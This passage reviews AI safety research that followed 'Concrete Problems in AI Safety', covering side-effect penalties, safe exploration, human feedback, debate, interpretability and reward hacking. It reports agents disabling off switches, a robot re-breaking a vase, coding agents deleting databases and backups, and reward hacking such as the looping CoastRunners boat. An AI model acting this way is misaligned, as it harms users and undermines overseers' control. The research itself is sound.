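In the room with one vase, suppose the auxiliary goals are arranging flowers in the vase, standing at the window and collecting broken china. If the robot does nothing, it can expect 10, 6 and 4 on these goals. If it breaks the vase, it can expect 0, 6 and 6. The penalty is 10 + 0 + 2 = 12 and the scale is 20, so with *λ* at 1 the short route is worth 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. The detour is worth a little under 0.8, because walking also brings the robot slightly nearer to some goals and further from others. If standing at the window were the only auxiliary goal, breaking the vase would carry no penalty.

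Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary goals did not have to be chosen carefully in their small worlds. They drew 30 reward functions at random for each trial, and even five were enough to avoid the side effects. They explain that an agent able to achieve one goal can usually achieve many others, so an action that makes a random goal unachievable is likely to do the same to the goals people care about.

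The 2 points for broken china show another difference between the two methods. Relative reachability normally counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) also counts gains. AUP counts gains because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five gridworlds. AUP passed every test when the agent could plan ahead with a perfect model of the world. A simpler version without planning disabled the off switch. Relative reachability failed two tests, one involving the off switch and the other a vase on a conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues attributed both failures to how its designers had set it up. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and rule of counting gains. The results are therefore better evidence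 about those two choices than about whether to count states or goals.

### What the world would have been like otherwise

Choosing the baseline turned out to be the hardest part. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, they saw the interference that *Concrete Problems* had predicted. In a simulated conveyor-belt restaurant, the agent took a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible.

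Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted removes that problem but creates another. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, with a penalty of 0.1 at every later step. Keeping the vase safe for fifteen steps gives a total penalty of 1.5, which is more than the reward. The robot gets a higher score if it collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it smash. Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the agent is penalized only once for each change.

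Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a case in which the step-by-step comparison fails too. A robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives a penalty for the coming damage when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing it. The researchers went back to comparing the outcome with a world where the robot had done nothing from the start.

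People want the robot to close the door but not to put the vase back on the belt, although both actions undo the effect of an earlier one. A penalty that counts only permanent losses, compared with what would have happened if the robot had never acted, gets both cases right. But it ignores damage that is slow to repair, and in 2018 tests by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with this penalty disabled the off switch. None of these designs got everything right, even in worlds with a few dozen states.

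### Larger worlds

Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is infeasible in any world of realistic size. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, introduced a harder test. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building some patterns and removing others. There are often fragile green patterns nearby, and damaging them does not change the agent's reward.

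Wainwright and Eckersley ask whether an agent can learn not to disturb its surroundings without explicit instructions, and they use a program to generate new training levels so that the agent can't memorise one layout. Both the design and the wording are very close to the room of vases experiment that *Concrete Problems* proposed in 2016. Wainwright and Eckersley cite that paper only as one of several surveys and as a source on distributional shift, so the close match is better evidence of its influence than the citations are.

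SafeLife scores side effects by running the world for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, and doing the same for a copy in which the agent never acted. The score is the amount of rearranging needed to turn one pattern of green cells into the other, so an agent with no side effects scores zero. Ordinary agents learned their tasks within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, when they stopped wandering about, but hardly fell further as they became more skilful. A simple penalty for changing the starting state helped somewhat in static worlds. In worlds with "spawners", which produce new living cells at random, it encouraged agents to destroy the spawners.

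In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested AUP on SafeLife, where a level can have billions of states. They used a single auxiliary reward function, produced by a small neural network that learned to compress what the agent saw during 100,000 random steps. They did not specify which patterns mattered.

| SafeLife task | Side effects with AUP, compared with the same algorithm without a penalty | Reward with AUP |
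|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with random spawners | 39% | 111% |

The result with spawners is impressive because that task was the least predictable, and the agent with the simple penalty usually earned no reward on it. The other results are more mixed. On two of the three still tasks, the agent with the simple penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP, though it also earned less reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight at a time. When they reran the first task on other sets of levels, AUP left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% on the original levels. A much heavier penalty made the agent stop moving.

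The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, which rewards an agent for staying able to do other tasks later, was also hard to scale. In a puzzle with two boxes, an agent without the method caused two side effects per round, an agent using the exact method caused none, and an agent using an approximation caused 0.53. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. The agent using the approximation caused 1.04 side effects per round, compared with three for the agent without the method.

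Other researchers took up SafeLife. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate "safety agent" that could transfer to new tasks. Turner's interest shifted to the concern that capable machines might seek power, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) collected the work on AUP under that topic.

Research on side effects passes the before-and-after test fairly well. Within four years of the agenda's publication, researchers had produced two penalties for side effects, two sets of test environments and a recognisable series of papers. Turner and colleagues quote a passage from *Concrete Problems* to explain the problem they address, and Krakovna and colleagues cite the agenda in the first sentence of their 2018 paper's introduction. The effort was small, though, and much of it came from people who had commented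 on the agenda or knew those who had.

### Safe exploration as a limit on cost

One common approach to safe exploration gives the agent a cost as well as a reward. If *J*ᵣ is the total reward that a way of behaving can be expected to bring and *J*꜀ is the total cost, the aim is to

maximise *J*ᵣ subject to *J*꜀ ≤ *d*,

where *d* is a limit set by the designers. This has an advantage over simply subtracting the cost from the reward. With subtraction, designers must decide in advance how many points a collision is worth, and a large enough reward can pay for any number of collisions. With a limit, they only have to say how much cost is acceptable. An algorithm can then adjust the price of a collision by itself, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent stays well below.

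In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds for this kind of problem. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei described it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Simple robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box among hazards whose positions change every round. Some of the hazards are fragile vases, but the cost function explicitly includes them, so the robot doesn't have to work out that vases matter. In the main experiments, the limit was a cost of 25 per round of 1,000 steps. The penalty-adjusting method kept roughly to the limit but lost some reward. A more elaborate algorithm, which Achiam and others had published in 2017, often exceeded the limit.

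Safety Gym comes close to the suite of hazards that *Concrete Problems* called for in 2016, and one of that paper's authors helped to build it. But a textbook had covered the mathematics of maximising reward under constraints by 1999, and the 2017 algorithm also came before the benchmark. *Concrete Problems* probably helped to get a shared test built, but it deserves little credit for the field, which was already growing.

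Work on safe exploration was originally concerned with robots damaging themselves while learning. That problem seldom arises with language models, which can try out bad answers in training without breaking anything. Researchers still use the constrained objective, however. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a learned measure of harm below a limit, using the same method of adjusting the penalty during training. Developers also train software agents inside isolated copies of a computer system. Amodei and colleagues had suggested exploring in simulation, but training robots in simulators was already common in 2016.

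### Distributional shift after 2016

*Concrete Problems* suggested building a speech recogniser that knows when it is uncertain. Within four months, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, neither of whom had worked on the agenda, posted *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples*. They used a classifier's confidence in its own answer to detect unfamiliar inputs, and tested the idea on images, text and speech. In their opening lines they cite *Concrete Problems* for the point that classifiers fail silently, with high confidence in wrong answers. The topic, the speech test and the citation suggest that the agenda influenced their work. However, they also cite a paper on adversarial examples for the same point, and four months is a short time to conceive and finish a project, so they may have had the idea independently.

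Much of the later work on distributional shift had other origins. *WILDS* (2021), by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, collected ten datasets in which the shift arises naturally, such as tissue slides from a hospital not included in training, or photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. Engineers in medicine and conservation would have met these problems without any agenda on AI safety. Language models have since made distributional shift harder to define, because it is hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar when the training data includes much of the public internet. Researchers now more often ask whether a model behaves the same way in use as it did in training and testing.

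### Software agents and the return of side effects

By 2025, side effects had become a practical problem because companies were letting language models edit files, run commands and manage databases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which measures how often agents exceed the scope of harmless tasks, cites two incidents. In July 2025, a coding agent destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude deleted a company's entire database and its backups in nine seconds.

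*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this failure "harmful success", meaning that the agent completes an innocent task but does unintended harm on the way. One set of automatic tests checks the task and another checks for harm, much as *AI Safety Gridworlds* paired a visible reward with a hidden score. Leading agents completed over 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% of them safely. The benchmark looks for situations in which harm is likely, so agents presumably do better in everyday use. The gap is still large, and it resembles the SafeLife result, where agents kept getting better at their tasks without becoming more careful.

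The problem has clearly returned, but the 2016 agenda is probably not the main reason. Researchers would have noticed it anyway once coding agents had deleted databases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (October 2026) calls itself the first benchmark for misbehaviour by coding agents, although *Overeager Coding Agents* had appeared that May. Researchers who missed a study from five months earlier are unlikely to be continuing a research programme from 2016.

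*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents and credits both AUP and *Concrete Problems*. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models, and penalizes the agent for any action that the overseers score very differently from a cautious default. This removes the need to estimate how well the agent could do on every auxiliary goal, which had helped confine AUP to small environments.

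### Does the framing fit real failures?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe objected to the whole approach in a 2020 workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They examined real incidents involving AI systems and concluded that the vocabulary of the 2016 paper describes some of what goes wrong but misses too much. The 2016 paper treats an accident as a departure from what the designers intended. Real failures also depend on the organisations that deploy a system, the people who operate it and those who live with the results, and safety measures can fail for the same reasons. Raji was familiar with the experimental work, having commented on a draft of the SafeLife paper.

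The deleted database supports their case. An impact penalty might have stopped the agent, but so might a rule that no automated tool can access the live data and the backups at the same time. Studying the agent's reward function would not lead anyone to that rule. The definition of an accident also leaves out harm that designers foresaw and accepted, however many people it affects.

Amodei and colleagues did not claim to cover everything. They wrote that a good method for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each system might fail, and they also supported separate work on fairness, privacy and policy. The recent benchmarks provide a stronger reply. The agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* did harm in a controlled test, with no careless manager or confused operator involved, so at least part of the problem is in the agents themselves. Small experiments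 can isolate that part, which is very hard to do by studying incidents.

The remedies may still end up closer to what Raji and Dobbe had in mind. The method in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* changed the actions available to the agents instead of adding a penalty to a reward function, and it reduced misbehaviour by up to 52% without making the agents worse at their tasks.

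## Authors who carried out their own proposals on human feedback

Anyone with a simulator could run the experiments on side effects, but research on scalable oversight soon needed paid human judges and then large language models, which few places outside the big AI laboratories had. Several people who wrote *Concrete Problems* worked in those laboratories. John Schulman was already at OpenAI in June 2016, Dario Amodei joined the next month, and Paul Christiano started there full-time in 2017.

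### A reward that the agent seldom sees

Amodei and colleagues built most of their section on oversight around semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward in every episode, or complete attempt at the task. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward in only a small share of episodes, although the designers still judge it on all of them. Those episodes can be random, but the authors were most interested in a version where the agent can ask to see the reward when it would learn the most from it. The goal is for the agent to learn quickly with few requests.

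The simplest approach is to ignore every episode without a reward, but then learning is very slow. A better one is to train a second model on the episodes where the reward is known and use it to predict the reward in the others. For the office-cleaning robot, the real reward might be a person's detailed inspection. The robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of the inspection fairly well, and that checking for visible dirt is even easier. Amodei and colleagues also expected such a robot to have no reason to hide a mess under the rug, because doing so would please the user without raising the real reward, though this is true only if the inspector sometimes looks there.

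Concrete Problems in AI Safety suggests starting with a balancing task in which the agent sees its reward in 10% of episodes, then moving on to Atari games. There, an agent might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen requests, such as asking how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up. If that worked, a person could supply the rewards directly, perhaps for a walking robot. The paper also mentions giving a system rough hints about its decisions as a whole, and having a top-level agent set tasks for agents below it.

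### Teaching by comparison

A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reached the last of these tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Christiano and Amodei were two of the six authors, and three of the others worked at DeepMind. The team hid the reward from the agent completely, so it had to learn the goal from people's judgements alone.

Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

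1. The agent acts in a game or simulator. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise a predicted reward, which comes from a neural network called the reward model.
2. The software picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the choices people have made so far, and the agent continues training on the new predictions.

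To learn from a choice, the reward model has to turn its predictions into a probability. Let *R*(A) be the total reward it predicts for clip A, and *R*(B) the total for clip B. Then

*P*(person prefers A) = exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))].

If the model predicts a total reward of 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, it gives a 73% chance that the person will choose A. If the totals were 4 and 1, the chance would be 95%. Training minimises the sum of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to each choice people made. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B, so a surprising choice changes the model more. The formula for the probabilities dates from 1952, and Elo chess ratings use a version of it to calculate the probability that one player beats another from the difference in their points.

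Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This was meant to make each question more informative, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing clips at random.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were sometimes as useful as error-free answers that a program computed from the true reward, and sometimes only half as useful. The human results are weaker evidence than the program's, because each comes from a single run, and on two tasks one of the authors did the judging.

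The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. On the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other cars. On Q\*bert it never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent never did as well as one trained on the real score, even with the error-free answers.

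The most useful result may be that a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. This result has no score to compare it with. A reward function for a backflip would be very hard to write, but almost anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

Using human judgement to train agents became affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game took about $25 of computing and five hours of human work, worth about $36 at the American minimum wage. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

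However, the judging had to continue throughout training. In one test, a program computed the feedback from the true reward and gave all of it at the start. An agent trained this way to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up the same rally forever.

### From games to language models

Christiano wanted to try the method on language models next. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI around then, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. This early history comes mainly from Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback).

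Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to summarization in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020). People compared two summaries of the same Reddit post instead of two clips. After training on these comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

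Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues extended this to instructions of all kinds in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the language model by reinforcement learning, with an algorithm that Schulman and others had published in 2017. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year. Carroll Wainwright and Alex Ray, who also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had worked on experiments close to the 2016 agenda, Wainwright on SafeLife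 and Ray on Safety Gym.

Human judgement was still expensive, and reading harmful answers is unpleasant work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of that judgement with a model's. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of principles written by people, and learned from the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices for harmlessness and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

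Constitutional AI is closer to the 2016 proposal than InstructGPT is in one respect, because it replaces expensive human judges with a cheaper AI model. It also depends on the model's understanding of words such as "harmful", which the designers of a cleaning robot could not have relied on in 2016. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* attributes this understanding to training on large amounts of human writing, and notes that Anthropic's present constitution for its model Claude relies on it.

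| Work | Authors of *Concrete Problems* who took part | Who compared the results |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Christiano, Amodei | People |
| *Learning to Summarize* (2020) | Christiano, Amodei | People |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Christiano, Schulman | People |
| *Constitutional AI* (2022) | Amodei, Olah | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness |

The authors' careers largely explain why they carried out their own proposals. Christiano finished a PhD in 2017 and, as Filan (2021) recounts, ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center. Jan Leike, second author of the 2017 human-preferences paper, took over that team in 2021 and later went to Anthropic. Amodei and Olah left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said the founders had known each other for years, and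 listed *Concrete Problems*, the human-preferences paper and interpretability among their earlier work. Schulman stayed at OpenAI until 2024.

### Debate, and answers that people can't check

Comparisons work as long as people can tell which result is better. That is easy with a backflip, but few people could say which of two long computer programs contains a hidden flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to address this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, taking turns to make short statements. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. The judge only has to follow the argument until it reaches a point that a person can check, which doesn't require solving the whole problem. The method assumes that keeping up a lie is harder than exposing one.

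"AI Safety via Debate" tested its proposal on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. The setup favoured debate, because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about their colour.

Later experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes the earlier studies and reports that judges are less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. More worryingly, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. But a consultant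 told to mislead is a weak baseline, because ordinary AI advisers choose their own answers and are often right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports one of the better results with human judges. People assessed claims about COVID-19, and debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. It helped people with mainstream views and sceptics about equally, so it did not just reinforce existing beliefs. A single adviser reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream views.

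*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries in five experiments with 507 people. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%. The paper also reports a benefit on related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the *p*-value is 1.0, so this is no evidence of a real effect. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.40%, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance. The results for AI judges matter because human judges are too slow to supervise AI systems on a large scale, and many plans for debate would use AI judges for most of the work.

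In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how well an overseer can supervise a stronger system. They treated oversight as a contest and gave both sides Elo ratings. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. When the supervised system had a 400-point advantage, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games, one of which involved finding a hidden backdoor in computer code. Even the success rate in debate is too low to be much of a safeguard.

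Human feedback went from a research paper to a product used by millions in about five years, but debate has not done so in eight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using oversight protocols like debate in production, though laboratories don't publish everything they do. Progress is also hard to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train faults such as deception out of models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, but the agents had public benchmarks to measure their success. Chen and colleagues list scalable oversight among the tasks that have no such measure.

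Irving still works on the problem, now as chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. In a public discussion with Irving in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions cannot align systems far more capable than people, and Irving strongly disagreed.

It is doubtful how much of this work can be credited to *Concrete Problems*, which did not suggest debate. The problem had also changed. In 2016 it was that careful judgement is too expensive to give often, and later it was that supervisors can't fully understand the systems they oversee. Researchers call both problems "scalable oversight" and often cite *Concrete Problems* for the second.

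### Did the agenda cause the work on human feedback?

In July 2017, Wiblin asked Amodei why *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had been written (*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin 2017). Amodei said that its philosophy was also behind the follow-up work that its authors and others had done "to implement the research agenda", and later gave the human-preferences paper as an example of progress. The technical overlap between the two papers supports this connection. The 2016 agenda suggested predicting the reward, choosing what to ask about, and moving from Atari games to robots with a person supplying the rewards, and the 2017 paper did nearly all of this.

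The dates suggest a different explanation. The section on oversight drew on an essay that Christiano had already posted, and his first post on training from human evaluations dates from 2015. He also had funding for related work. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended $50,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute for a project on "Counterfactual Human Oversight". The acknowledgements in *Concrete Problems* mention a grant to Christiano from the same institute with a 2015 number, presumably the same one.

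Others had worked on learning from human feedback for even longer. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained agents this way in 2009. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking people questions closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others. The main contribution of their 2017 paper was scale. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, while the simulated robots in the 2017 paper had dozens. The 2017 paper also used short clips, which let people judge about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the work.

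The 2017 paper cites *Concrete Problems* twice, once for the worry that a system's objectives may not match ours and once for strange behaviour that a faulty reward can produce. Neither citation credits the agenda with the method. This is weak evidence against the agenda's influence, since two of the paper's authors had co-written the agenda and may have seen no need to credit themselves. Still, the agenda seems mainly to have announced research that Christiano already intended to do.

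Concrete Problems in AI Safety may also have helped in other ways. Amodei told Wiblin that many people at OpenAI doubted whether anyone could usefully work on safety yet, and that he had been trying to change their minds with both papers. The safety team then consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to join. Working together on the agenda may have made it easier for the two to collaborate afterwards. Christiano had considered using only computer-generated feedback, but Amodei, by then his manager, persuaded him to use real people.

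There is also some sign of uptake outside OpenAI. Chelsea Finn and colleagues at Berkeley posted *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* within six months of *Concrete Problems*. In their version, a robot receives a reward in some settings and has to keep learning in others where it receives none. But *Concrete Problems* thanks Finn for helpful discussions, so any influence may have come through conversation.

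Christiano thinks that somebody else would have trained models on human feedback sooner or later, but recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to considered training on expensive human judgements impractical. One critic replied that before ChatGPT the only other leading laboratory to have built the necessary system was Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI. The critic omitted DeepMind, which trained a chatbot called Sparrow on human feedback in 2022, but Irving had moved there by then and was one of Sparrow's authors. All three laboratories therefore had people from the same small group.

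The main rival explanation for the adoption of human feedback is its commercial value. Amodei and colleagues predicted in 2016 that semi-supervised methods would probably be useful whether or not they helped with safety. Products sell better when they follow instructions, so companies had a strong reason to adopt the method once somebody had shown that it worked. The authors' persistence probably better explains the early years, when the results were backflips and Atari scores.

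### Interpretability, which got one line

Chris Olah's career suggests that the agenda's list did not decide what its authors worked on. Olah, who was joint lead author of *Concrete Problems* with Amodei, had already spent years on visualising what happens inside neural networks, but understanding a network's internals was not one of the five problems. It appears near the end, under "transparency", in a list of six related topics that also includes privacy and fairness. Amodei and colleagues ask how we can understand what complicated machine-learning systems are doing and cite four works, one of which Olah wrote and another he co-wrote, but they do not discuss the question or propose an experiment.

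When Wiblin asked which important problems the agenda had left out, Amodei named transparency first and said that Olah was very excited about it. But Amodei doubted that understanding every piece of a network would be enough. A large network has more units than anyone could read, so researchers would still need a way to use that understanding to correct bad behaviour.

Olah continued this work at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that together do a recognisable job, such as detecting curves in an image. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, extracted millions of features from a version of Claude. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into almost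 every conversation. This partly answers Amodei's doubt by showing that researchers can use what they find inside a model to change what it does, although making a model safe would take much more than this.

Olah did not create interpretability as a whole, and many of the papers that Toner and Acharya counted have no connection to this group. *Concrete Problems* limited itself to accidents but did not advise anyone against interpretability, and it described research on the six related topics as urgent and very promising. Still, interpretability grew without the section, definition or suggested experiment that an agenda is supposed to provide.

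Side effects had all three, but the field stayed small for years, and none of the six authors made it their main work. These three topics clearly fit the view that people matter more than lists, but three cases can't separate the effect of the authors from that of money and timing. Human feedback made products better, while side effects did companies little harm until they gave software agents access to real databases. Interpretability is the best evidence for the importance of people, because in its early years it wasn't one of the five problems and had no obvious commercial use.

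Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote Concrete Problems in AI Safety, co-founded Transluce in 2024. It is a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

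## Which terms spread and which did not

AI companies now write about "reward hacking" in their safety reports and training studies, and consumer technology sites use the phrase too. *Concrete Problems* presented the term to machine-learning researchers in 2016, but the term's spread does not show that the paper led to the research it proposed. Later researchers may have taken the problem from the paper, or they may have borrowed only the term for something they had found themselves.

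### A new name for older problems

Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking a generalisation of wireheading, in which a system takes control of whatever produces its reward. The term alludes to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. They also draw on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The law can apply to an agent that doesn't tamper with anything but pushes a score so high that it no longer tracks what the designers wanted.

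Amodei and colleagues list six ways in which reward hacking can arise:

- The agent sees only part of the world, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes.
- Complicated systems have more bugs, and some of those bugs affect the reward.
- Abstract goals need a learned reward function, which may give very high scores to strange inputs.
- A measure that normally goes with success, such as the use of bleach, stops doing so under heavy optimisation.
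- Feedback can amplify part of the reward, as when an advertising system prints popular ads in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- Some physical device has to compute the reward, and the agent may be able to tamper with it.

Concrete Problems in AI Safety puts "reward hacks" in quotation marks and gives no source for the phrase, which suggests that it was not yet standard. The behaviour was already familiar. In one of the paper's examples, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. The paper's proposed experiment also built on earlier work, extending the "delusion box", a device with which an agent can alter what it sees, from a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. Concrete Problems contributed the list of causes and a common name for them.

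DeepMind's 2017 test environments included a small version of that experiment. An agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. If it steps on a particular square, all the tomatoes look watered, but a hidden score counts only those that have actually been watered. Orseau was on the team, so the idea may have come directly from the 2011 paper.

### A boat race and several rival names

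The best-known example came six months after the agenda. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. According to an article from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the boat found a sheltered lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It scored more than it could have by completing the race normally, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

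Amodei and Clark's post introduced the problem as a "misspecified" reward function. DeepMind's 2017 team called it "reward gaming" and credited the problem to that post, not to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, noted that such failures had various names.

Google DeepMind (2020) preferred "specification gaming", meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result. Victoria Krakovna and others at the laboratory had collected a long list of examples. They explained the boat example as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards along the way to make learning easier. In this case the small rewards changed the best strategy. During these years the boat example seems to have spread further than any one name for the behaviour,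 so researchers could easily have learned of the problem from it without reading the agenda.

### When is a substitute reward safe?

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward function, which scores what the designers want, with a proxy, which the agent trains on. Write *T*(π) for the true reward that a way of behaving, π, can be expected to bring, and *P*(π) for its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, for which

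*P*(π) < *P*(π′) and *T*(π) > *T*(π′).

An agent that switches from π to π′ then raises its score and makes the result worse.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the robot scores more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen and the robot follows a fixed plan, the robot can't score more by doing something the owner likes less.

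That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 on both measures. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on 90% of days is worth 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the two plans in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever agents may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions rates everything equally.

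The definition is very strict, as its authors admit. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only reversal involves excellent behaviour that no agent would find by chance. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

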